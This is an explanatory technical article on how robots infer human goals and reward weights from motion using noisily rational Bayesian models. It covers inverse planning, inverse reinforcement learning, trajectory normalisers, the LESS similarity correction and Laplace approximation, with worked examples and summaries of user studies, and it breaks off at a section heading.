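# Inferring human goals and preferences from behaviour with approximate Bayesian methods in robotics

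## How a robot infers a goal from actions

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from their actions. Robots that share a workspace or controls with people need to do this because people rarely announce what they want, and a robot that waits for the motion to finish has usually waited too long to help. The standard approach assumes that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of a hidden goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer that goal from how likely each possible goal would make the observed motion. Researchers call this *inverse planning* because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to actions. The exact calculation is seldom possible, so much of the practical work goes into approximating it.

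In a simple example, a person's hand rests on a table at (0, 0), 2.5 units from a cup at (2, 1.5) and 6 units from a box at (6, 0). As the hand begins to move, a robot arm across the table has to judge which object the person wants. A move along the x-axis heads straight for the box but also brings the hand closer to the cup, so it suggests that the person wants the box but doesn't prove it.

### States, actions, goals and preferences

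A *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next. Here it is the position of the hand, since the cup and the box don't move. An *action* is what the person does in one step. A *trajectory*, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states and actions, and a *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good a motion is from the person's point of view. *Cost* is negative reward, so the person prefers motions with lower cost.

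The robot may need to infer a person's *goal*, an end state the person is trying to reach, usually one of a short list of candidates. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), a person's avatar and a virtual robot share a screen with five or six tasks, and the robot infers from the avatar's motion which task the person is heading for. The robot's belief is then a set of probabilities, one for each candidate, that add up to one.

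Or the unknown may be a set of preferences about how to move. Two people can both reach for the cup while one swings wide of an open laptop and the other goes straight over it. They share a goal and differ in how much they care about the laptop. The usual way to express this is to describe a trajectory by a few measured features φ (its length, its closeness to the laptop, its height above the table) and to write the reward as a weighted sum:

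R(ξ; θ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

The *reward weights* θ measure how much the person cares about each feature. They vary continuously, so the robot's belief about them is a probability density over possible weights. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) treats such parameters as part of the person's hidden state, which the robot has to estimate much as it would estimate the position of an object it cannot see. Bayes' rule applies in the same way whether θ stands for a goal or for reward weights.

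### Bayes' rule and the noisily rational person

Suppose the robot sees an action a. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis once the behaviour has been taken into account:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′)

P(θ) is the *prior*, the probability the robot assigned to goal θ before the hand moved. P(a | θ) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a person with goal θ would take action a. The denominator sums over all the hypotheses so that the posteriors add up to one. The rule itself isn't specific to robots or people, so all the assumptions about human psychology are in the likelihood, which is also where most errors can arise.

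One could assume that people always take the best action available. That theory is brittle: if a person who wants the cup lets the hand drift along the x-axis for a moment, the likelihood of that drift under "cup" is zero, the posterior for the cup falls to zero with it, and no amount of later evidence can bring it back. The *noisily rational model*, also called Boltzmann rationality, is more forgiving. An option's probability grows exponentially with its reward:

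P(a | θ) = exp(β R(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(a′; θ))

Here the sum runs over the actions the person could have taken, and its value is the *normaliser*, which turns exponentiated rewards into probabilities.

The *rationality coefficient* β sets how closely the person is assumed to follow the reward. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing from watching the person. As β grows, the model puts more probability on the best action, approaching all of it as β goes to infinity. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) points out that in this limit each observed choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as every alternative. The robot then discards every hypothesis that breaks the constraint, which makes the inference brittle again because one mistake by the person can rule out the true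 goal.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. Measure progress in centimetres where before it was in metres, and β has to shrink by a factor of a hundred to leave the probabilities as they were. A value of β quoted without its reward function therefore says little about how rational anybody is, and estimating it from data is a problem in its own right.

One reason to use an exponential comes from the psychology of choice. In 1959 Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) note that a single property characterises Luce's model, independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is on offer. Setting the weights to exp(βR) gives the noisily rational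 model, which has this property because the ratio for options a and b is exp(β(R(a) − R(b))), which does not involve any other option.

The other answer comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose all that one knows about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by an amount ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The principle recommends the most spread-out of them, because any other would build in an assumption that nobody has evidence for. So one maximises −Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to the probabilities adding up to one and the average reward being the best reward minus ε. With β as the Lagrange multiplier on the reward constraint, the solution satisfies

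log p(a) = β R(a) + constant

which is the exponential form again. Jeon and colleagues offer this derivation for a *satisficing* person, one who settles for good enough, and a larger ε gives a smaller β.

Neither argument is evidence that people behave this way. The first derives the formula from an axiom that human choices may not obey, and the second justifies it only as an assumption to make when one knows almost nothing else.

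### One update, worked by hand

In the table example, the hand can move either one unit along the x-axis, to (1, 0), or one unit towards the cup, to (0.8, 0.6). The reward of a move is how much closer it brings the hand to the goal.

| | Move along the x-axis | Move towards the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Progress if the goal is the box | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Progress if the goal is the cup | 0.70 | 1.00 |

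The robot has no reason to favour either object, so each has a prior of one half. The hand moves along the x-axis.

With β = 1, a person who wants the box makes this move with probability e^1.00 / (e^1.00 + e^0.77), about 0.56. A person who wants the cup makes it with probability e^0.70 / (e^0.70 + e^1.00), about 0.42. The equal priors cancel, and the posterior for the box is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.42), or about 57%, up from 50% before the move.

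With β = 5, the same two likelihoods are about 0.76 and 0.18, and the posterior for the box is 81%. The hand movement is the same in both cases, but the robot now assumes the person is more careful, and a careful person who wanted the cup would probably not have wasted a move.

The prior matters just as much. Suppose the person reaches for the cup four times out of five at this hour, so the cup has a prior probability of 80%. The x-axis move then raises the probability of the box from 20% to about 51% at β = 5, but only to about 25% at β = 1. A robot that models movement well can still infer the wrong goal if its prior doesn't match the user's habits.

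The inference also depends, less obviously, on the list of moves the person is assumed to have chosen from. If the designer enters the x-axis move twice, as two headings too close to tell apart, then at β = 5 seeing one of them gives the box 74% instead of 81%, even though nothing about the person has changed. This happens because the model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it treats a near-copy of an option as a full competitor. Jeon and colleagues raise the broader worry that implicit sets of options are risky. The alternatives are known when a person picks one of two motions on a screen, but when a person simply moves, the robot has to assume what else they might have done, and that assumption may be wrong.

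### Where the method came from

Research on inferring goals from actions predates the Bayesian approach. In early work on *plan recognition*, Schank and Abelson in the 1970s and Kautz and Allen in the 1980s described goals and their subtasks in logic, then looked for goals that the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient for. Later researchers made the inference probabilistic, so that evidence could favour a goal without proving it. But many of them had to specify the probability of each action given each goal in advance or estimate it from a large body of recorded behaviour. If the robot instead assumes that people plan rationally, it can use a planner to generate these probabilities, even for a room it has never seen.

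Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether human observers reason like this. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze 17 squares wide and nine high with three marked goals. In each of 99 stimuli, the animation stopped partway and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The model gave every step a penalty proportional to its length until the dot reached its goal, computed the expected penalty of each action, and turned those penalties into probabilities with the exponential rule and a β.

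The most informative stimuli had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went around the wall, participants judged the goal that the gap led to most directly to be less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, they did not draw this conclusion from the same path. A path is evidence about a goal only when compared with the alternatives the dot could have taken, and the planner supplies those alternatives.

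The researchers compared several models of what a goal might be, and a rule of thumb based only on the dot's latest step. In a second experiment, another 16 people judged after the fact which goal the dot had been pursuing earlier. In a third, 23 people predicted its next route from its earlier ones. The table gives the average correlation between each model's output and the human ratings, cross-validated to avoid favouring the more flexible models.

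| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal may include a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The full planning model's correlation of 0.97 with participants' ratings is only slightly higher than the 0.96 for a rule of thumb based on the latest step. For most paths, the latest step is as good a guide to the goal as the full model. The difference came from a small group of stimuli in which the latest step fitted two goals equally well but the earlier route favoured one of them. In two such examples, participants rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, while the rule of thumb made them about equally likely. A robot meant to help early will encounter many such cases, so the planning model is useful, though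 on fewer occasions than its correlation might suggest.

A low best-fitting β may reflect something missing from the model rather than carelessness in the person. In the first experiment, with the same people and stimuli, the model with one fixed goal fit best at β = 0.5, and the model whose goals could change fit best at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fit best at a lower β, which assumes noisier actions.

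These experiments measured how people interpret movement, so a close match with human observers is only indirect evidence of how people move, which is what a robot needs to know. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that the mental models we use to read other people may be simpler than the behaviour they describe. The maze is also an easy case because the goals are marked and everybody has been told to regard the dot as an agent.

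The approach also extends beyond mazes drawn on a screen. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) recruited 46 people and gave them written descriptions of a game-show contestant collecting keys to reach one of three trophies. In NIPE, a language model translates the descriptions into code, and a Bayesian inverse planner then infers the contestant's goal. Across 18 scenarios, NIPE predicted people's ratings of the goal better than language models of that year did when asked directly.

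Machine learning researchers arrived separately at a similar problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to recover a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour and characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which any behaviour is optimal.

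Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), responded by keeping the whole set and assigning probabilities to its members. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three others. A high reward in any of the three would explain the behaviour, so there is little reason to settle on a single answer. Their likelihood applies the noisily rational model to one action at a time, but replaces the immediate reward with the *Q-value*, the total future reward a person can expect after taking an action now and acting optimally from then on. The table scene didn't need Q-values because progress in a straight line already accounts for the future, but it would not if a wall were in the way. In tests on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies closer to the true ones than Ng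 and Russell's algorithm did, though the experts were simulated programs, not people.

A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the exponential rule to entire sequences of decisions, with a single normaliser for all the sequences. They used noisy, imperfect records of real driving. They also showed how to infer a driver's destination from the first part of a route, which is the same problem as the cup-and-box example, but on a road map.

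### Why the exact calculation fails

Exact inference is easy in the maze because it has only 153 squares and three marked goals, so a computer can work out the value of every action in every square for each goal. Two things become unmanageably large when an arm replaces the dot.

One difficulty is the number of possible rewards. Five reward weights with only 20 possible values each give 3.2 million hypotheses to score, and each needs a planner to work out what a person with those weights would do. Ramachandran and Amir avoid scoring them all by using an algorithm that samples reward functions, visiting those with high posterior probability more often. Each step compares just two reward functions, so the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels and never has to be computed. The algorithm still needs the optimal policy for every reward function it visits. It finds each one by updating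 the previous policy, which usually takes a few steps of planning, but a robot that must respond while a person's hand is still moving may not have time for thousands of these updates.

The other is the number of possible motions. The maze's nine actions allow about 2.5 trillion sequences of 13 moves. The path of a seven-joint robot arm, recorded at 50 moments, takes 350 continuous numbers to describe. To score a whole trajectory against all the others, the robot has to integrate over that 350-dimensional space. Sampling over rewards does not remove this integral, because it is part of the likelihood and its value changes with θ. The integrals for two hypotheses therefore differ and do not cancel when the robot compares them.

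## Assigning probabilities to whole trajectories

The *trajectory-space form* of the noisily rational model treats a complete motion as a single choice among all the complete motions the person could have made:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(−β C(ξ; θ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−β C(ξ′; θ)) dξ′

C is the cost of a motion, and θ is the goal or the reward weights. The integral in the normaliser Z runs over every alternative motion ξ′. On a grid, where a motion is a sequence of squares, the integral becomes a sum.

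Because Z changes with θ, a robot that leaves it out can draw badly wrong conclusions. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of features that are never negative, such as the length of the motion and its closeness to a laptop. If all the weights are zero, every motion has zero cost and scores exp(0) = 1, the highest possible score. A robot that dropped Z would conclude from any motion that the person cares about none of these features. Z prevents this because zero weights also give every alternative a score of 1, which makes Z as large as possible, so the observed motion gets only a tiny share of the probability. Z cancels only when it has the same value for every hypothesis, as with two cups placed as mirror images on either side of the hand.

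### The likelihood of an unfinished motion

Say the hand started at S and has reached U, and the robot wants to know how likely that piece of motion is if the goal is G. Every complete motion that begins this way consists of the observed piece followed by some completion from U to G, so the robot adds up the probabilities of all of them. If costs add up along the way, the cost of each complete motion is the cost so far plus the cost of the completion. The exponential of a sum is a product, and the part about the past comes out of the integral:

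P(ξ_S→U | G) = exp(−β C(ξ_S→U)) × ∫ exp(−β C(ξ_U→G)) / ∫ exp(−β C(ξ_S→G))

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, used this formula (with β absorbed into the cost) for a person who steers a robot arm towards an object while a program works out which object it is and helps. The first factor is small if the motion so far has a high cost. The second measures how many low-cost trajectories remain from the current position to the goal, and the denominator measures how many there were from the start. The likelihood is therefore high when the motion so far has a low cost and good routes to G remain, relative to the routes available from the start. When the hand hasn't moved, U equals S, so the likelihood is 1 for every goal and the posterior equals the prior.

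If the cost function is the same for every goal, the first factor is also the same and cancels in Bayes' rule. As Dragan and Srinivasa point out, the posterior then depends on the path so far only through its start and current position, so a hand that wandered to U and one that went straight there from the same start give identical posteriors. The start is still useful, because a rule that ignores it and picks the object nearest the hand can favour one that the person has been steering past.

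The derivation works only if a trajectory's cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. A cost such as the greatest height the hand reaches above the table isn't the sum of a past part and a future part, so the formula fails for it unless the designer includes the greatest height so far in the state.

### Summing over every path on a grid

On a grid a computer can evaluate both integrals without listing the paths. Let Z_s be the sum of exp(−β × cost) over all paths from square s to the goal. Every path begins with one move, so the sum for a square follows from the sums for its neighbours:

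Z_s = Σ exp(−β c(s, a)) Z_s′

Here a ranges over the moves available at s, c(s, a) is the cost of the move, and s′ is the square it leads to. At the goal itself Z is 1. Writing V(s) for log Z_s gives

V(s) = log Σ exp(−β c(s, a) + V(s′))

Ordinary *value iteration*, a standard planning algorithm, uses the same equation, except that it takes a maximum where this one takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. That logarithm is a "soft" maximum, close to the largest term when one move is far better than the rest and somewhat higher when several are about equally good. *Soft-maximum value iteration* applies the equation repeatedly at every square of the grid until the values stop changing. A single run for a goal produces Z for every square, so the robot can look up the sums from S and U in one table while the hand is still moving. If the penalty for each move is too small, the number of long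 paths grows faster than their weights shrink, and the sum is infinite unless the designer caps the length of a path.

The cup-and-box scene is simple enough to calculate on paper if each move takes the hand one column to the right. The cup is two columns over and one row up from the hand, and the box is four columns over in the hand's own row. A straight move has a cost of 1, a diagonal move up or down has a cost of 1.4, and β is 5. Two paths lead to the cup, each with one straight and one diagonal move. Nineteen lead to the box, but the straight one supplies about four fifths of the total because its cost is much lower than the others'. The hand now makes one straight move.

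| | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over paths from the start | 2.00 × e^−12 | 1.22 × e^−20 |
| Sum over paths after the straight move | 1.00 × e^−7 | 1.11 × e^−15 |
| Likelihood of the straight move | 0.50 | 0.91 |

With equal priors, the posterior for the box is about 64%. The likelihood for the cup is exactly one half because a person who wants the cup can make the diagonal move first or second at the same cost. Without the denominator, the cup would be ahead by about 4,900 to one in the first row, before the hand had moved, because it is closer.

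This method suits people crossing a room, since a position on the floor takes only two numbers. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) assumed that pedestrians move efficiently towards their destinations, and learned the cost of walking through different surroundings from observed behaviour. Because the cost depends on features of the environment instead of fixed locations, the model can still make predictions after the surroundings change, or in a different building. The robot used these predictions to plan paths that balanced its travel time against getting in people's way, and the researchers report a measured improvement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, write that soft-maximum value iteration gave the probability of each destination. They judge this technique intractable for manipulation, which involves many dimensions.

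On a floor divided into 100 by 100 squares, with eight moves from each, one sweep takes 80,000 evaluations. A seven-joint arm with 20 positions per joint has 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, configurations. At each step, every joint can turn either way or stay still, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 moves, so one sweep for one goal takes about 2.8 trillion evaluations. Even this grid is too coarse to be useful. Twenty positions to a full turn are 18 degrees apart, and turning the shoulder by 18 degrees moves a hand 70 centimetres away by more than 20 centimetres. If the cost depends on how fast the joints move, the state must also include their speeds, which squares the number of states.

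Some continuous problems have formulas for these integrals. If the state changes linearly with the person's actions and the cost is quadratic, all the distributions involved are Gaussian, and the formulas take one set of matrix operations per time step. However, a quadratic cost describes a pull towards a target much better than it describes an obstacle in the middle of the table. For other costs in many dimensions, the robot has to approximate the integrals, for instance from a sample of trajectories or with Laplace's method, which fits a Gaussian around the lowest-cost motion.

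### Training the model to get the goal right

The usual way to learn the cost function is to choose the parameters that make a set of recorded trajectories as probable as possible. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019), in *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, object that the model is then used for a different task, inferring the person's goal. Bayes' rule would give true posteriors if the likelihoods were true, but likelihoods estimated from limited data contain errors, and training on trajectories does nothing to keep those errors from favouring the wrong goal. They therefore adjust the parameters to maximise the probability of the correct goal given part of the motion.

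Their update rule follows from the formula for unfinished motions. For each candidate goal g, compute

Δ_g = E[φ(S→g)] − φ(S→U) − E[φ(U→g)]

This is the difference between the features the model expects of a fresh trip from S to g and those of a trip that goes the way the person actually went. The gradient of the log probability of the true goal is then

Δ_true − Σ P(g | ξ_S→U) Δ_g

When the model gives the true goal a probability of 1, the two terms are equal and the parameters don't change. Otherwise, each wrong goal affects the update in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so most of the correction comes from the goals the model confuses with the true one. This objective can have several peaks, unlike a concave one, so the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Starting from the parameters learned on trajectories guarantees that the result is no worse than those parameters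 on the training data. In the experiments, three different starting points led to very similar parameters.

In the main test, 18 people stood in front of a depth camera and steered a Baxter robot's arm towards one of ten hanging balls, five on each side. They made 1,080 reaches in all. Gaurav and Ziebart kept the problem linear and quadratic by tracking the position, velocity and acceleration of the robot's hand and ignoring its joints. They also used a prior that favours targets near the hand's current position. The table gives the percentage of motions for which each method picked the right ball out of five.

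| Share of the motion seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest ball | 21.4 | 28.6 | 58.6 | 100 |
| Trained on trajectories | 28.6 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Trained on goals | 28.6 | 35.7 | 92.8 | 100 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and early in the motion no method does much better. By 80% of the way through, even the nearest-ball rule is perfect. The gain comes between these points and is large at 60%, but the table has no margins of error, and the test set may have been small, since all but one of the scores below 100% are multiples of one-fourteenth.

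The second test used CAD-120, a set of 120 depth-camera videos of everyday activities such as making cereal, which the researchers divided into shorter actions like reaching and pouring. With 60% of a motion seen, training on goals raised accuracy from 84.1% to 90.1%, and with 80% seen, from 90.4% to 100%. But for much of the motion, it lowered recall averaged over the classes (the share of true cases of each class that the method finds). With 40% seen, recall was 81.0 with the new training and 91.4 with the old. Both tests assumed a workspace free of obstacles and a goal that stays the same. Another reason for caution applies if the robot must also predict where the hand will go next, because parameters chosen to separate goals can't fit the recorded trajectories better than parameters chosen to fit them.

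### When many trajectories are nearly the same

The model's form causes an error that better training doesn't fix. Suppose a person can walk around a table by three routes with the same reward. Two go left and differ by a few centimetres, and one goes right. The model gives each route a probability of one third, so the predicted probability of going left is two thirds. If the person is choosing between left and right, that probability should be about one half. A designer can delete duplicates from a short list of moves, but trajectories are continuous, and almost every one has countless neighbours that hardly differ from it. Trajectories through a wide passage have more of these neighbours than trajectories through a narrow gap.

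Whether this is a mistake depends on why people deviate from the best route. If they wobble at random, a wide passage may well deserve more probability, since more wobbles fit through it. If they first decide which side to take, the number of possible routes on each side should hardly matter.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, built a model for people of the second kind. It adapts a rule from economics in which a person first chooses an attribute, such as the colour of a car, and then chooses among the options that have it. LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", divides the score of each trajectory by the amount of similar company it has:

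P(ξ | θ) ∝ exp(−β C(ξ; θ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

The similarity s is a Gaussian function of the distance between two trajectories' features, so it is highest when the features are identical and decreases as they diverge. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it decreases.

In the three-route example, similarity is scaled so that identical routes score 1, and the right-hand route has zero similarity to the others. If the two left-hand routes have similarity s, each has a total of 1 + s, counting its similarity to itself, and the right-hand route has a total of 1. The probability of going left is then 2 / (3 + s). This is one half when s = 1, because the duplicates count as one option, and two thirds when s = 0, because they count as two, as before. A bandwidth that is too wide also removes the correction. If all three routes look alike, they all receive the same discount, which cancels, and the probability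 is again two thirds.

To test the idea on people, Bobu and colleagues asked 80 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to choose a route across a small grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group saw a left and a right route of equal length around an obstacle, and 47.5% of those who took one of them went left. The other group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the original right route and equally long. In this group, 41% went left. The standard model had predicted 23%, and LESS had predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%.

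The data differ significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people, however, the 95% interval around 41% runs from roughly 25% to 57%, so the study only narrowly rules out the standard figure and is still compatible with a good deal of crowding. The researchers also set the similarities themselves for this prediction, counting one route on the left and three on the right, so the result supports discounting in general but is little evidence for any particular bandwidth. Participants chose among a few drawn routes, which are easier to study than a moving arm but quite different from it.

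### What the discount does to inference

When a robot infers reward weights θ, the discount for similar trajectories affects the result only through the normaliser, where crowded regions of alternatives now carry less weight. The observed trajectory's own discount is the same under every θ, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Under the standard model, the robot learns too little from a demonstration in a crowded region, where many alternatives are nearly as good, and too much from one in a sparse region, where few are.

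Bobu and colleagues simulated a robot that had to learn which of two objects to avoid. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model and ran both kinds of inference on all of them. Each kind of inference did better on demonstrations from its own model, as one would expect, so the case for LESS still depends on whether people behave as it predicts.

The team then had 12 people guide a real seven-joint arm carrying a coffee mug, and asked them to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Nobody can compute the normaliser exactly for such an arm, so the robot estimated it from a random sample of trajectories, and the researchers measured how much the posterior varied between samples. In the laptop task, LESS gave a more consistent posterior with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. LESS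 had a similar advantage in the table task, while the body task showed a difference only at 1,000.

When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the result reversed and the standard model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few of the 12 demonstrations are likely to fall in sparse regions, where they dominate standard inference and pull it towards the same answer each time. That answer may be wrong, but the arm experiments could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because the participants' true reward weights are unknown.

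LESS also adds a new possible source of error, because it judges the similarity of trajectories only by the features the designer lists. If people group routes by side of the table and the robot has no feature for sides, it will discount the wrong routes. In one simulation, similarity depended on two features that the robot lacked, and LESS still inferred the weights better than the standard model did. Its inventors warn that this may not hold generally, because if a missing feature made every option look different to the person, their choices would be close to what the standard model predicts. Comparing the raw trajectories requires no features, but then two motions that differ only in some irrelevant detail count as different.

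Units also affect the distance, because a feature measured in centimetres contributes a hundred times as much as the same feature in metres. The bandwidth σ can be chosen from data by finding the value that makes a sample of trajectories most probable under a smooth density built from that sample. In Bobu and colleagues' formula, each trajectory also counts as its own neighbour. This term grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero, so a working version has to leave it out. LESS also makes the original computation harder, because every trajectory in the normaliser now needs its own integral. For a sample of 1,000 trajectories, the robot has to compare a million pairs, but only once, because their similarities don't depend on θ.

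## Laplace's method for the intractable normaliser

In the coffee-mug experiment, the robot estimated the normaliser Z from a random sample of trajectories, and its conclusions varied from one sample to the next. Laplace's method needs no sample. Because exp(−βC) shrinks quickly as the cost C rises, most of the integral may come from trajectories close to the lowest-cost one. Near that trajectory, C is roughly a quadratic bowl, and the integral of exp(−βC) for such a bowl has a known formula in any number of dimensions.

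### From the cheapest trajectory to a formula

Let k be the number of values needed to describe a trajectory between two given endpoints. Call the cheapest trajectory ξ*, its cost C*, and the deviation of any other trajectory from it δ = ξ − ξ*. A second-order Taylor expansion of the cost around ξ* gives

C(ξ) ≈ C* + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the cost in each of the k directions. H is the *Hessian*, the k × k matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the cost curves upwards. At the cheapest trajectory every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step downhill would lead to a cheaper one. The gradient term therefore disappears, and the constant comes out of the integral:

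∫ exp(−βC(ξ)) dξ ≈ exp(−βC*) ∫ exp(−½β δᵀHδ) dδ

The remaining integrand is a Gaussian without its usual scaling factor. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of H splits the integral into k separate ones, and a direction with curvature h contributes √(2π/(βh)). The product of all the curvatures is the determinant |H|, so

Z ≈ exp(−βC*) (2π/β)^(k/2) / √|H|

With β = 1 this is exp(−C*)(2π)^(k/2)/√|H|. The exponential gives the height of the peak and the other factors give its width. If the cost rises steeply around its minimum, |H| is large and Z is small for a given C*, because few other trajectories are nearly as good as the best one. The formula is exact if the cost is quadratic.

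The seven-joint arm's path consists of 350 numbers, so the Hessian has 61,425 distinct entries. Computing its determinant takes fewer than 350³, or about 43 million, multiplications, whereas one sweep of value iteration takes trillions of evaluations. The robot also has to find ξ*. Trajectory planners already do this, though the trajectory they return may be the best only in its neighbourhood.

### The excess-cost rule

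The likelihood of an unfinished motion contains two of these integrals, one over completions from the current position U and one over complete trips from the start S. Dragan and Srinivasa replaced both with Laplace's formula. Leaving out factors that are the same for every goal when the trips have equally many steps, the result is

P(ξ_S→U | G) ∝ exp(−β [C(ξ_S→U) + C*_U→G − C*_S→G]) × √(|H_S→G| / |H_U→G|)

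If the ratio of determinants is also the same for every goal, it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves

P(G | ξ_S→U) ∝ P(G) exp(−β × excess cost)

The *excess cost*, the expression in square brackets, is the cost so far plus the minimum cost to finish, minus the minimum cost of the whole trip from the start. It is the smallest amount by which the cost of the whole motion can exceed the minimum, and it occurs if the person makes no further mistakes. A goal loses probability if the motion so far would be a wasteful way to reach it.

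Suppose the hand in the table scene has moved straight along the x-axis to (2, 0), and take path length as an illustrative cost.

| | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Shortest trip that passes through (2, 0) | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Shortest trip from the start | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Excess | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A nearest-object rule picks the cup. With equal priors, the excess-cost rule gives the box a probability of 1/(1 + e^−β), which is 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. This rule measures how much of a detour the hand has made for each goal, and the hand has made none for the box.

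Laplace's method doesn't justify path length as the cost. Sliding one point of a straight path along the line leaves the length unchanged, so the Hessian has zero curvature in that direction, its determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite Z. For their user data, Dragan and Srinivasa used the sum of squared speeds, which is quadratic. Suppose every trip takes six time steps and the hand has used two of them to reach (2, 0). The excess is then 0 for the box and about 1.52 for the cup, so the box gets 82% of the probability at β = 1. Because the cost is quadratic, this calculation involves no approximation. Euclidean distance with a uniform prior is still a sensible rule of thumb, and Jain and Argall (2019) note in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* that it is often used in practice.

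### What the determinant contributes

Dragan and Srinivasa drop the determinants when the cost is quadratic because the Hessian is then the same at every trajectory. But the Hessian can still differ between hypotheses, and dropping the determinants then changes the posterior over those hypotheses.

Suppose x measures how far a hand carrying a mug strays sideways from a line. A relaxed person has the cost ½x² and a careful person has the cost ½ · 100x². Both costs have their minimum of zero at x = 0, which is exactly what the robot observes. With β = 1, the normalised density at that point is √(k/2π), where k now stands for the curvature of the cost. The density is 0.40 for the relaxed person and 3.99 for the careful one, so with equal priors the robot assigns a 91% probability to the person being careful. Without the determinants, both hypotheses would score exp(0) = 1 and that probability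 would stay at 50%.

The 91% makes sense because a careful person is nearly always close to the line, while a relaxed person is there only some of the time. Any deviation smaller than about 0.22 favours the careful hypothesis. Without the determinants, the two hypotheses would score equally at x = 0 and the relaxed one would score higher everywhere else, so the robot could never conclude that somebody is careful. The determinant therefore matters most when inferring reward weights, because they change the curvature directly.

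A similar quantity appears in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), where a robot learns from a few demonstrations by inferring the plan behind them. In its model, a person first chooses a plan and then a way of carrying it out, with a separate β for each choice. The normaliser over the ways of carrying out a plan counts as evidence about the plan. A plan with many workable versions can therefore be more probable than one whose best version has a slightly lower cost but leaves no room for error. When all the versions of a plan lie around a single local minimum of the cost, the determinant measures this room for error, which the excess-cost rule ignores.

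### A test on recorded motions

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the excess-cost rule on eight students who steered a robot arm with their own arm movements, which a skeleton tracker turned into arm positions. Two objects stood on a table, and the students had to make the robot grasp the farther one. Each student did eight trials with different kinds of assistance. Afterwards, the researchers applied two predictors at every point of the recorded motions and measured how much of the time each predicted the right object. One was the excess-cost rule with squared hand speed as the cost, and the other picked the object nearest the hand.

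The excess-cost rule predicted the right object for significantly more of the motion than the nearest-object rule did (F(1,112) = 1020.95, p < 0.001). An F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the leftover variation, so a value this large indicates a very consistent advantage but doesn't measure its size. In the plotted example, the nearest-object rule switched to the right object only at the end, while the excess-cost rule identified it much earlier. Prediction was also significantly easier when the robot's assistance was timid (F(1,112) = 7.62, p < 0.01), because people moved less precisely when an aggressive robot did more of the work.

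This comparison was the worst possible for the nearest-object rule, since the target was always the farther object. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge this and estimate that with a fair mix of targets the rule's average success rate would be almost 0.5 higher, but they say the excess-cost rule would still do better. The study had no trials with the nearer object as the target, however, so it did not measure how often the excess-cost rule is wrong in that case. It also used only two objects, and prediction gets harder with more.

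Jain and Argall later used the excess-cost rule, with distance as the cost, as a baseline in studies with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. They report that their own method, which also uses the direction of the person's joystick commands and allows the goal to change, did better than existing methods.

### Goals in a line

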